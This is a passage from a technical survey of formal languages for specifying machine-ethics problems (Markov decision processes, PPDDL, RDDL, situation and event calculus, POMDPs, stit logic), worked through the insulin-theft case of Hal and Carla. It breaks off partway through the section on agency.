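# Formal specification languages for machine ethics: can one formalism represent environments, agents, objectives and norms?

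## What a moral specification contains, and when one formalism can represent another

Machine ethics is research on building machines that take moral considerations into account when they act, whereas computer ethics studies how people use computers. The name dates from 1987, but researchers first met to discuss putting the idea into practice in 2005. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers that built such a machine or described one in enough detail for someone else to build it. According to *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), the usual goal is what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent, which contains a statement of moral principles and reasons from it to a choice. A cash machine handles money honestly because its programmers made it accurate, but it is not an explicit ethical agent because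 it contains no representation of honesty.

Before a program can work on a moral problem, somebody has to state the problem in a language the program can read. Researchers have used logics of obligation, planning languages, Markov decision processes, games and other notations, and a problem written in one of these rarely runs in software made for another. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, complained that the field had no formal way to specify its problems, and especially no way to state moral constraints precisely. It might be fairer to say that the field has many formal ways to do this but no shared one. This raises the question of whether one *formalism*, meaning a formal language together with the mathematical structures that give its expressions meaning, could represent all these problems. The answer depends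 heavily on what a moral problem contains and on what it takes for one formalism to represent another.

### The lost insulin

One case recurs in this literature. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. His neighbour Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house. Hal does not have permission to enter the house or take anything from it, and taking the insulin may endanger Carla's life because she will need it later. Is he justified in taking it?

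*Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) reports a dispute over this case, which comes from legal theory. Jules Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie replied that a penniless Hal would also be justified in taking it, because no one should die of poverty, and concluded that Hal cannot be obliged to pay even when he has the money. Christie's conclusion does not obviously follow, because a duty to pay could apply only to people who are able to pay. A formal language needs a way to write "obliged to pay, if able" in order to represent what Coleman and Christie disagree about.

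Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turn the story into a small numerical model based on the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Hal's regular delivery of insulin arrives in two hours, so only two hours matter. In each hour that he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15 (because the stolen insulin was not enough for him), only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

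A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or to each state at each time. Hal has three policies that differ in their effects. Multiplication gives the probabilities for each. For example, his chance of surviving two hours of waiting is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

| Policy | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take at once | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
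| Wait one hour, then take | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Wait both hours | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

These probabilities are stipulated and have no medical basis. In the larger version of the story that Kolker and colleagues build for their experiments, 0.6 is Hal's chance of dying in ten minutes, whereas in the smaller version it is his chance of dying in an hour. The case still works as a test, because anyone who wants a machine to reason about Hal has to supply some probabilities or choose a language that doesn't use numbers.

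### Language, theory and solver

The insulin model distinguishes fairly well between a specification language, a moral theory and a solver, which people who talk about "implementing ethics" often confuse. A specification language is the formal language for stating the problem, which here covers Hal's states, his actions and the probabilities. A moral theory gives the criteria for judging what the language describes. A solver is the program that computes an answer from the description and the theory.

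Suppose the theory is a simple utilitarianism that assigns a value of −10 to each death. Taking the insulin at once then has an expected value of −5, waiting an hour and then taking it has −8, and waiting throughout has −8.4, so Hal should take it at once. Under an absolute theory on which any probability of breaking the law is wrong, Hal should wait throughout, even though the states, actions and probabilities are the same. Kolker and colleagues let the people in charge give each theory a rank, and the higher-ranked theory takes precedence when two conflict. In their larger model, the program has Hal steal the insulin when his welfare and Carla's have equal rank, and stay at home when Carla's ranks higher.

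The solver is another choice. One standard method repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value until the estimates settle. Another explores only the promising states that Hal can reach. If both are correct, they return equally good policies and differ only in the time they need. So a machine that lets Hal die may have a bad description of the situation, a bad theory, or a bug, and each needs a different fix.

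Surveys of the field have moved towards this separation. Tolmeijer and colleagues criticise an earlier classification for mixing technical approach and ethical theory in a single category, and they classify each machine on the two dimensions separately. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which ethical theory each machine embodied, and after several rounds they still disagreed on four papers. Tolmeijer and colleagues also sent their classifications to the systems' designers. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes, mostly minor. Evidently a reader cannot always tell which moral theory a finished system embodies. Zhong and colleagues use a slightly different division, between the source of moral guidance, the method of decision and the evaluation of the result, but they too keep the guidance separate from the method that uses it.

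However, this separation is incomplete in more than one way. One problem is that the language can favour a particular moral theory. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that stating ethics as a reward on outcomes fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Baum and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that has enough charge left to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to get back to its charging station afterwards, when other emergencies are likely later. A designer can set the probabilities so that recharging maximises expected utility. Some ethicists would say that the robot should save the patient anyway, and even those who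 disagree might not want to build a robot that patients could see turning away. Baum and colleagues conclude that designers need explicit constraints as well as utilities. A consequentialist could reply that the loss of trust can be included in the utilities, but choosing a language that offers only utilities assumes that this reply is right.

The solver can also contain moral assumptions that are missing from the specification. When two theories have equal rank in the model of Kolker and colleagues, the ranking cannot settle conflicts between them, so another procedure is needed. Theirs evaluates each policy in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes and selects the one with the least probability of justified regret. That is a substantive moral idea, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Other researchers settle conflicts between theories by a kind of vote. With the same states,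 theories and ranks, the two procedures may well give different answers about Hal. A complete specification would have to include the rule for settling such ties, or the people who read it would not know what they were approving.

### Six ingredients, and what the story leaves open

A moral specification has to cover six things. The *environment* consists of the possible states of the world and the ways actions change them, where a state describes everything the model includes about the world at one moment. The specification must also say who the *agents* are and what each of them can do. It needs *objectives* that rank policies, or whole courses of events, as better or worse, and *norms* that make conduct obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often under a condition. Finally, it has to express *uncertainty* and describe the agents' *interaction*, since the result often depends on what several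 of them do at once.

Readers of the insulin story seldom notice that anything is missing, because they fill the gaps from common sense. Programs cannot do this, and past attempts to encode the case are a good record of what the story leaves out.

The environment was the first part to cause problems. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe each person by three yes-or-no facts: whether the person has insulin, has money and is alive. Anyone with insulin lives, which rules out two of the eight combinations and leaves six per person, or 36 for the pair. But this encoding appears to let Hal simply buy insulin, which the story plainly excludes. When Atkinson, Bench-Capon and their co-workers turned the encoding into a running simulation, the program went wrong until they added details that aren't in the story. They added a fact about whether the chemist was open. They replaced "alive or dead" with three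 grades of health, because Carla was dying before she could spend Hal's compensation on new insulin. They also gave money three grades, so that compensating Carla would make some difference to her when she already had enough.

The story does not specify whether Hal or Carla has money, so there are four possible initial states, and the verdict varies among them. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis, if the two lives count equally and both count for more than anyone's money, Hal should take the insulin unless neither of them has money. He must compensate Carla only if he has money and she has none. If both have money, he may either pay or not.

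Hal also does not know whether Carla has money. The 0.6 in the small model expresses uncertainty about what will happen, whereas Carla's bank balance is a present fact that Hal cannot see, so two initial states that call for different conduct look the same to him. The small model cannot represent this uncertainty because it has a single, known initial state. A third kind, *moral uncertainty*, is about which moral theory or standard is correct, and no amount of information about Carla would remove it.

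The small model has one agent. It represents Carla only by her probability of dying, which must account for everything she might do to save herself. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, Carla can act too. She can buy more insulin if she has money, so what follows from Hal's theft also depends on her. By contrast, *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) encodes the case with only two actions, take or don't take. This encoding leaves out compensation, so it cannot represent the argument between Coleman and Christie.

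On objectives, the reader learns that Hal needs insulin to live, but not how much his life should weigh against Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish five rankings of the two people's lives and their freedom (here meaning having money to act with). These range from a selfish Hal, who puts his own money above Carla's life, to a sacrificial Hal, who puts her money above his own life. The norms are also incomplete. "Without permission" implies a prohibition, but the reader has to decide whether necessity suspends it or whether paying afterwards makes amends. In their larger model, Kolker and colleagues write down two versions, an absolute ban on stealing and a ban that allows stealing with compensation.

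All of these encodings describe actions and their results. An earlier treatment, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), uses no states or probabilities. It describes a moral dispute by a set of arguments, a record of which argument attacks which, the value each argument promotes or defends, and a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. Some arguments survive under every possible ranking, so people who rank the values differently can still agree on them. This is a useful way to lay out the quarrel over Hal, but it is less clear whether it describes the same problem as the table of probabilities above. That depends on what "represent" means.

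### Four things "represent" can mean

In the most familiar sense, formalism B represents formalism A if a translation takes each sentence of A to a sentence of B that is true in a situation exactly when the original is true in the corresponding situation. Logicians aim for something like this when they encode one logic in a more powerful one. The two treatments of Hal do not match by this standard, because arguments and ranked values have no place for the small model's figure of 0.15, and translating in the other direction requires inventing that figure.

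Truth-preserving translation is of little use, though, for comparing formalisms that rank courses of action. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 ways of stating objectives, therefore uses a definition based on rankings. It splits a decision problem into an environment and an objective. The environment *E* contains the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the distribution of initial states. The objective only orders the policies available in *E* from better to worse, with ties allowed. For a formalism *X*, let Ord_X(*E*) be the set of all orderings that objectives written in *X* can produce in *E*. Then *X* is at least as expressive as *Y* if, for every environment *E*, Ord_X(*E*) contains Ord_Y(*E*).

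Although a machine needs only the best policy, they consider orderings of policies because training often fails to find the best one. An objective that also ranks the other policies correctly is more likely to steer training well along the way.

The insulin case shows how much such a definition depends on which policies count. Over Hal's three policies, the absolute theory ranks waiting throughout first and the two policies that involve taking the insulin tied below it, because any chance of theft rules a policy out. A single numerical reward can produce exactly the same order if it keeps the penalty of 10 for each death and adds a penalty of 5 for taking the insulin. The expected penalty is then 5 + 5 = 10 for taking it at once, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 for waiting an hour and then taking it, and 8.4 for waiting throughout.

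Subramani and colleagues, however, also count policies that choose at random, and then no reward function can represent the ban on theft. Suppose Hal takes the insulin with a probability of one in a million. The absolute theory ranks this policy equal to certain theft. But expected reward changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so if every policy with some chance of theft has the same expected reward, the policy with no chance of theft must have that reward too. The reward function then fails to rank avoiding theft above theft. Kolker and colleagues leave random policies out, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision, so the same fine represents the ban in their setting but not under Subramani and colleagues' definition.

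The definition is also permissive in that it compares orderings one environment at a time, so a designer may write a new reward for each. The fine of 5 is right for Hal only because taking the insulin means a loss of 5 in expected deaths. If taking it were safer and the loss were 2, the fine would have to be 8. This is acceptable when comparing formalisms in the abstract, but somebody who wants to write one rule for a household robot, before anyone knows which houses it will work in, needs a single translation of the rule that holds everywhere.

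A further sense of "represent" takes length into account. A perfectly accurate translation is useless if it is far too long. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) makes this precise for planning languages, which describe actions so that a program can find a sequence of them, a plan, that reaches a goal. The simplest of these languages is basic STRIPS, from 1971. Each action in it has a list of facts that must hold beforehand and a list of facts that it makes true or false, whatever the circumstances. Richer languages add conditional effects. For example, "Take the insulin" might have the effect that Carla dies *if* she has no money. Basic STRIPS can express this with two actions, one for taking the insulin when Carla has money and one for taking it when she has none. But an action whose effects depend on ten independent conditions needs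 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and each new condition doubles the number.

Nebel defines a *compilation scheme* from one planning language to another. It translates the facts and actions of a domain and leaves the particular initial state and goal alone, apart from small fixed adjustments. The translated domain must have a solution exactly when the original has one, and its size may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the original size). The translation may take unlimited time, because the aim is to compare how concisely languages can express a domain, not how quickly a translation can be found. Schemes fall into three grades by how much longer the plans become: at most a constant number of steps, a constant factor, or a polynomial amount.

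Negative conditions, such as "Carla does not have money", can be removed without making plans longer, by treating "has money" and "has no money" as two separate facts and updating them together. Conditional effects cannot be removed if plans may grow only by a constant factor. They can be removed if plans may grow polynomially, because extra steps can check the conditions one after another. Nebel doubts that this is much use in practice, since the planners of the time could handle only plans of well under 100 steps.

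The result most relevant to machine ethics is that two features can each compile into a simpler language even when their combination cannot. Incomplete descriptions of the state, which we need if Hal does not know whether Carla has money, compile into basic STRIPS without lengthening plans. Conditions built freely from "and", "or" and "not" compile into it with polynomial growth in plan length. No scheme compiles a language with both features into basic STRIPS, even if it allows polynomial growth and unlimited translation time. Combining the six ingredients into a common language for ethics is likely to raise similar problems. Nebel notes that his proofs cover only translation between planning languages, so they do not settle how concisely a logic of obligation can express a decision process. The same test applies to such cases, but the answers would have to be worked out anew.

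Finally, one can require that a program still be able to reason with the translation. The weak form of this requirement is that some program always reaches an answer eventually, and the strong form is that it does so in a tolerable time. A concise translation guarantees neither. Deciding whether a plan exists is equally hard in the worst case for every language in the family that Nebel studies, from basic STRIPS to the richest, even though the languages differ sharply in how briefly they can state a problem. Among formalisms for stating objectives, greater expressive power seems to add more computational difficulty. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison, which can reproduce every ordering that the less expressive ones can, are all intractable to optimise in general. Kolker and colleagues meet the same difficulty in practice. Their framework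 could accommodate a moral theory based on the entire spread of possible outcomes instead of a single expected value, but this would cause what they call "exponential blowup", and they recommend their present algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Why the easy answer is not enough

If a representation only has to preserve truth and orderings, Python can trivially represent all the other formalisms, because a programmer can write any environment, theory or norm that a computer can process as a program. A strong enough logic will do nearly as well. But this is little help in checking a specification. No checker can reliably decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, or, for the same reason, whether it will ever have Hal break into a house. A regulator who receives the program can run it on examples, but those runs do not show what it will do in other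 cases.

Nebel's restriction on compilation schemes guards against a subtler version of the trivial yes. If a translator could look at the whole problem, including the initial state and the goal, it could solve the problem first and then write down a tiny one with the same answer. As Nebel points out, all planning languages would then be equally expressive. In ethics, the equivalent is a translator that reads the story of Hal, works out that Hal should take the insulin, and outputs "take the insulin". Any language with a word for the action would then count as able to represent the specification, even though the output omits everything needed to apply the specification to the next case or to dispute the verdict.

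The question is whether one formalism can state all six ingredients without the specification becoming vastly longer, in a form that programs can still reason about and that the people who must approve it can read. No theorem covers the last requirement. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the "stakeholders who must approve a system before deployment", meaning owners, regulators or the people affected. Few of them will be logicians, but they would need to be able to find in the text that each death counts for 10 and that Carla has no choices of her own.

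A short specification can still be hard to understand or easy to misread. When Nebel compiles complex conditions into basic STRIPS, he introduces two new facts for every part of every condition, one for whether the part is true and one for whether the program has evaluated it yet. The output is compact by the standards of complexity theory, but a patient's representative on a hospital committee would understand very little of it. The fine of 5 is even shorter, and over Hal's three policies it exactly reproduces an absolute ban on stealing, but anyone who reads it will think stealing is acceptable when the benefit outweighs the fine.

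## Environments: states, actions and uncertain outcomes

The environment describes how the world works, and researchers state it in two main ways. Some list the states and give the probability of moving from each state to every other. Others describe a state by the facts that hold in it, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. The choice affects how long a specification is and which morally relevant facts its writer is likely to leave out, even though the environment may look like the least controversial of the six ingredients.

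### Listing every state

Kolker and colleagues define a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps as a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *H*⟩. *S* is a finite set of states and *A* a finite set of actions. *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, so for any *s* and *a* these probabilities add up to 1. *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step, and *H*, the horizon, is the number of steps before the problem ends. If a policy chooses action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, its value there is

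*V*(*s*, *t*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1)],

where the sum runs over all next states *s*′, and *V* is zero at the horizon. A solver can therefore work backwards from the end. With a value of −10 for each death, the last hour of waiting before Hal's delivery is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6, and two hours are worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4. The rewards belong to the objective, and the rest of the tuple describes the environment.

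In the small insulin model, two rows define nearly all of the environment. They give the transition probabilities from the initial state, in which Hal is alive but has no insulin.

| Action | Hal alive, still without insulin | Hal dead after waiting | Both alive after the theft | Only Hal dead after the theft | Only Carla dead | Both dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
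| Take the insulin | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The rows are easy to check, and any solver for Markov decision processes can use them. But the column headings only help human readers. The program has six labels and no information about what the states have in common. Adding whether the chemist is open therefore splits every state in two, and the new states need their own rows.

### Describing facts and actions

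The best-known language of the other kind is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A domain file declares the types of object, the predicates (yes-or-no facts about objects) and the actions. A separate problem file lists the particular objects, the initial facts and the goal. As in STRIPS, each action has requirements, here called its precondition, and effects.

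Basic PDDL is deterministic, so it cannot state that both people survive the theft with probability 0.6. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, describe an extension called PPDDL that can. In its notation, the action looks like this:

```
(:action take-insulin
  :parameters (?taker ?owner - person)
  :precondition (and (alive ?taker)
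                     (has-insulin ?owner)
                     (not (has-insulin ?taker)))
  :effect (and (has-insulin ?taker)
               (not (has-insulin ?owner))
               (probabilistic
                 0.15 (not (alive ?taker))
                 0.15 (not (alive ?owner))
                 0.10 (and (not (alive ?taker))
                           (not (alive ?owner))))))
```

The listed probabilities add up to 0.4. PPDDL treats the remaining 0.6 as an outcome with no further changes, so both people live. Facts not listed in the action's effects stay the same.

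With *n* yes-or-no facts there are up to 2ⁿ states. The action above uses four facts (whether Hal and Carla are alive and whether each has insulin), which gives 16 states. Adding whether each has money gives 64. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576 states, and a full table for one action, with a row and a column for each state, has about a trillion entries. Even a table that leaves out the zeros and the states where the action is impossible may need half a million entries. In PPDDL, each new fact adds one line to the declarations, and the action stays the same length unless the fact affects the theft or the theft affects it.

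*Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) notes that a finite set of objects, together with predicates and actions of this kind, determines a Markov decision process. A program can therefore always produce the table from the text. The text mostly saves work for the writer and the reader, because many solvers expand it before they start, as most entrants in the 2004 competition did.

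Using variables for the taker and owner shortens the text further. In a block of flats with 100 residents, the same action covers 9,900 pairs of people. But it also gives every pair the same probabilities of death, although the figures come from a story about two particular diabetics. Someone filling in a table would have to enter 0.15 for each pair, and might wonder whether it was right for that pair.

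A prohibition that someone can break has to be specified somewhere other than in an action's preconditions. A precondition defines when an action is possible, and PPDDL treats an attempt to apply an action whose precondition is not met as an error. If Carla's permission were a precondition of taking her insulin, stealing it would be as impossible for Hal as taking insulin from an empty fridge, and the model could not describe what he owes her after the theft.

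PPDDL also has no static causal laws, which derive some facts in a state from others. *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019), which proposes another probabilistic action language, points out that PPDDL therefore cannot express recursive definitions. For example, PPDDL has no general way to define "acts for, directly or indirectly", under which a robot that acts for a nurse also acts for the doctor the nurse acts for. PDDL gained such definitions in version 2.2, but PPDDL builds on version 2.1.

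RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, has been the competition's standard for probabilistic problems since 2011. It organises the description around variables instead of actions. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, each state variable has a function that gives its next value, or the probabilities of its next values, from the current state and actions. Carla's survival would have one function that covers the theft, her own illness and whether the chemist is open. This structure suits events that nobody chooses. RDDL also allows several actions in one step, as when Carla goes out to buy insulin while Hal breaks in.

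In the insulin case, Hal and Carla each die with probability 0.25 after the theft. If the writer models each death with a separate function, the deaths are independent and the probability that both people die is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, but in the story it is 0.1. To correct this, the writer can add an intermediate variable that draws one of the four outcomes, and make both people's survival depend on it. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) notes more generally that complex probabilistic processes may need large and complicated networks of variables in RDDL.

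### Two logics of change

John McCarthy introduced the *situation calculus* in 1963, and Ray Reiter gave it its usual modern form in 1991, in which a situation is a finite sequence of actions. *S*₀ is the start, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*. Facts take a situation as an argument, as in Alive(Carla, *s*). For each fact, the writer supplies an axiom of this form: the fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. This deals with the frame problem, the need to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of Carla's front door. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) uses a similar form, with one formula for when an action makes a fact true and another for when it makes it false. If both formulas hold, the fact keeps its old value.

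Since a situation contains every earlier action, a formula can refer directly to a past theft. The writer can also state that Hal or Carla has money without specifying which. The basic calculus has no probabilities, although David Poole has combined it with a logic of random choices. Because the calculus allows full first-order logic, no program can settle every question that can be asked in it.

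The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, uses a timeline. Its statements specify which events happen when, which facts each event starts or ends, and which facts hold at a given time. A fact persists until an event ends it. This suits a dated record (Hal took the vial at nine and paid at noon), while the situation calculus is more convenient for comparing what would follow if Hal took the vial or waited. The event calculus has no probabilities in its basic form either.

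### What a state leaves out

For planning, a state needs only the facts that help predict what happens next. Once Carla is dead, the rest of the model runs the same way whether Hal took her insulin or she dropped the vial. Moral judgement often depends on this difference. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines one consequentialist assessment of a plan as the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state. If those facts cover only who is alive and who has insulin, the theft and the accident get the same score. Kolker and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their model has one state for Hal's death after waiting and another for his death after the theft, even though the same person survives in both.

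The model also needs a record of promises. If Hal leaves a note promising to pay by Friday and doesn't pay, he has broken a promise only because he left the note, which may have been thrown away by then. Omissions are harder to represent, because a list of what Hal did does not include what he could have done. If he waits and dies with a phone in his hand, the model contains a failure to call an ambulance only if calling one was among his available actions. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) defines responsibility over histories that contain the state at each step and what every agent did, which at least preserves information needed for such judgements.

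Who has already been harmed can matter as much as who will be harmed next. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness over a series of decisions often depends on the history, and often needs to hold during the process as well as at the end. Suppose a clinic has one spare vial a week for Hal and Carla. If Hal gets it for the first six months and Carla for the next six, they have received equal amounts by the end of the year, but Carla had a fair complaint halfway through. PPDDL keeps a running total of reward, but preconditions and conditional effects are not allowed to refer to it, so it cannot serve as a memory of past harm.

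### Putting the past into the present

The usual remedy is *state enrichment*, which adds the relevant part of the past to the present state. In a minimal example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), the designer wants to reward an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, and so adds one bit that records whether the goal has already been true. The bit does not change how the world behaves. For a rule that Hal must compensate Carla, a variable with three values is enough: no theft, theft unpaid and theft repaid. If he has seven days to pay, "unpaid" splits into one value for each day and one for "overdue", for a total of ten values.

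*Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, shows how a program can do this automatically. The designer writes the behaviour to reward in a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously" and "since". For each state, the program works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and attaches the result to the state. For example, when the reward is for Hal's first payment after a theft, a payment now earns it only if, one step ago, a theft had happened and no payment had followed. The only fact about the past that the enriched state has to include is whether a theft is still unpaid. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best policy is also best for the original problem.

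Each extra yes-or-no record can double the number of states, and keeping the whole history can add far more. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that recording histories of length *H* can take up to the order of (|*S*| + |*A*|)^*H* states. With six states and three actions, histories of 24 entries could take about 8 × 10²² forms. A good summary is much smaller. To combine objectives that discount the future at different rates, the same paper needs only one additional number per objective. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) constructs a monitor, a small machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks how far a formula has been satisfied. The number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. The combined model pairs each monitor state with each environment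 state, so the ten-value record of Hal's debt turns six states into at most 60.

The more serious problem is probably that the designer must foresee what the state will need to record. Bacchus and colleagues say that finding a good enrichment by hand "requires considerable cleverness". Their algorithm finds one automatically, but only for behaviour that somebody has thought to write down. Suppose a hospital decides in its robot's second year that patients whom the robot previously kept waiting should now have priority. If the state has no record of who waited, the robot cannot reconstruct it. A separate log of everything would help, but it would take up storage and reduce patients' privacy, and it would still omit whatever the first year's sensors and predicates did not cover.

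### Known odds, hidden facts and ignorance

An ordinary Markov decision process is enough when the agent knows the probabilities and can see the current state. Even then, a solver may not use the probabilities well. The planner that did best overall in the 2004 competition ignored them and made a new plan whenever something unexpected happened. Younes and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the many test problems that were ordinary planning problems with some noise added. Replanning works when a robot drops a cup of coffee and can fetch another, but it can't reverse an outcome such as Hal's death.

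If the agent cannot see the whole state, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations, the probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) of observing *o* when action *a* leads to *s*′, and an initial *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over states. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o*),

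where the sum runs over the old states *s*, and Pr(*o*), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose Hal has no money. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis, he should take the insulin if Carla has money and leave it if she has none. He starts out believing with probability 0.5 that she has money. Then he notices a new car outside her house, which he would see with probability 0.8 if she had money and 0.3 if she did not. His belief rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. With a POMDP, we can also represent phoning Carla first and weigh what Hal would learn against the risk of delay. How sure he should be before he breaks in is a moral question that the POMDP does not settle.

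Belief states are a form of state enrichment, since they summarise everything the agent has done and seen. However, they are hard to compute with, because a belief over *n* yes-or-no facts consists of 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

PPDDL and RDDL each have part of what Hal's case needs. PPDDL allows a random initial state, so it can say that Carla has money with probability 0.5. But *IPC 2004 Probabilistic Planning Track* (Younes and Littman) lists full observability among the competition's restrictions, so the planner sees her bank balance as soon as it starts. RDDL has observation variables, so her balance can stay hidden. But in pyRDDLGym, the main software for running RDDL, each problem begins in one fixed state (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022, *pyRDDLGym*), so the writer has to add an opening step that draws Carla's balance at random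 before Hal does anything.

*AI Planning* (2024) uses the name nondeterministic planning for problems in which an action has several possible outcomes of unknown probability. In conformant planning, the agent could start in any of several states, observes nothing while acting, and needs a plan that works from all of them. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) expresses such plans in a logic with a knowledge operator, where the agent knows something if it holds in every state that might be the actual one. A penniless Hal has no conformant plan, because taking the insulin is wrong in one of the possible states and leaving it is wrong in the other.

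Sets of probabilities lie between these extremes. Suppose Hal knows only that each hour of waiting kills him with some probability *p* between 0.2 and 0.9. Taking the insulin at once leads to 0.5 expected deaths whatever *p* is. Waiting for both hours leads to 1 − (1 − *p*)² expected deaths, which ranges from 0.36 to 0.99, so waiting is better if *p* is below about 0.29. The range alone does not settle what he should do. A rule that picks the policy with the best worst case favours theft, but it also makes whether Carla loses her insulin depend on the most pessimistic estimate of Hal's danger. Anyone who approves the specification should be able to see that rule.

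The languages cover these kinds of uncertainty unevenly:

| Language | Known probabilities | Partial observation | Possible worlds without probabilities | Versions and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | No | No | In extensions | Latest version 3.1; many planners |
| PPDDL | Yes | No | No | Version 1.0; partial support in PDDLGym |
| RDDL | Yes | Yes | No | pyRDDLGym 2.x |
| Situation calculus | In extensions | In extensions | Yes | The programming language Golog |
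| Event calculus | In extensions | In extensions | Yes | Logic-programming systems |
| EPDDL | No | Yes | Yes | The plank toolkit |

EPDDL is the newest of these. The organisers of the first *International Epistemic Planning Competition*, a track of the 2026 International Planning Competition, developed it to describe what agents know and how actions change their knowledge. None of the planning languages in the table has a standard construct for a set of probabilities. If a writer lists a POMDP's states in full, a package such as R-universe's *pomdp*, for the statistics language R, can update beliefs and compute policies.

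Software can also change what a specification does in practice. Taitler and colleagues report that when an action violates a precondition, pyRDDLGym by default prints a warning, substitutes a default value and continues, but the user can make it stop with an error instead. Two people can therefore run the same RDDL text and see different behaviour. Planners also often support only part of a language. The numeric tracks of the 2026 International Planning Competition use a subset of PDDL 2.1. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 of the 22 competitors in that year's main contest for finding optimal plans had poor support for conditional effects or none. A specification in which Carla dies *if* she has no money to replace her insulin is valid PDDL, but many of those planners could not have used it as written.

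## Agents: choice, causation and intention

In a Markov decision process, the agent is whoever picks the action, and nothing in the definition represents Hal. That is enough for theories in which only an action's outcomes matter. In other theories, it also matters whether Hal caused a death or merely failed to prevent it, and in some, what he was trying to achieve.

### Choice among histories

Stit logic, which grew out of work by Belnap, Perloff and Xu, studies sentences of the form "the agent sees to it that *A*". *Session 8*, a set of seminar notes from Ruhr University Bochum, develops the logic's semantics from a 2001 book by John Horty. The semantics represents time as a tree of *moments*, each with one past but possibly several futures. A *history* is a complete branch of the tree. "Carla will die" may be true on one history and false on another, so sentences are evaluated at a pair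 *m*/*h*, a moment and a history that passes through it.

An agent's choices at *m* are a partition of the histories through *m*: they divide these histories into groups that do not overlap and that together include them all. By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside one group. A present choice cannot separate histories that divide only later. If Choice(*m*, *h*) is the group that contains *h*, the truth condition is:

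*m*/*h* ⊨ [Hal] *A* if and only if *m*/*h*′ ⊨ *A* for every *h*′ in Choice(*m*, *h*).

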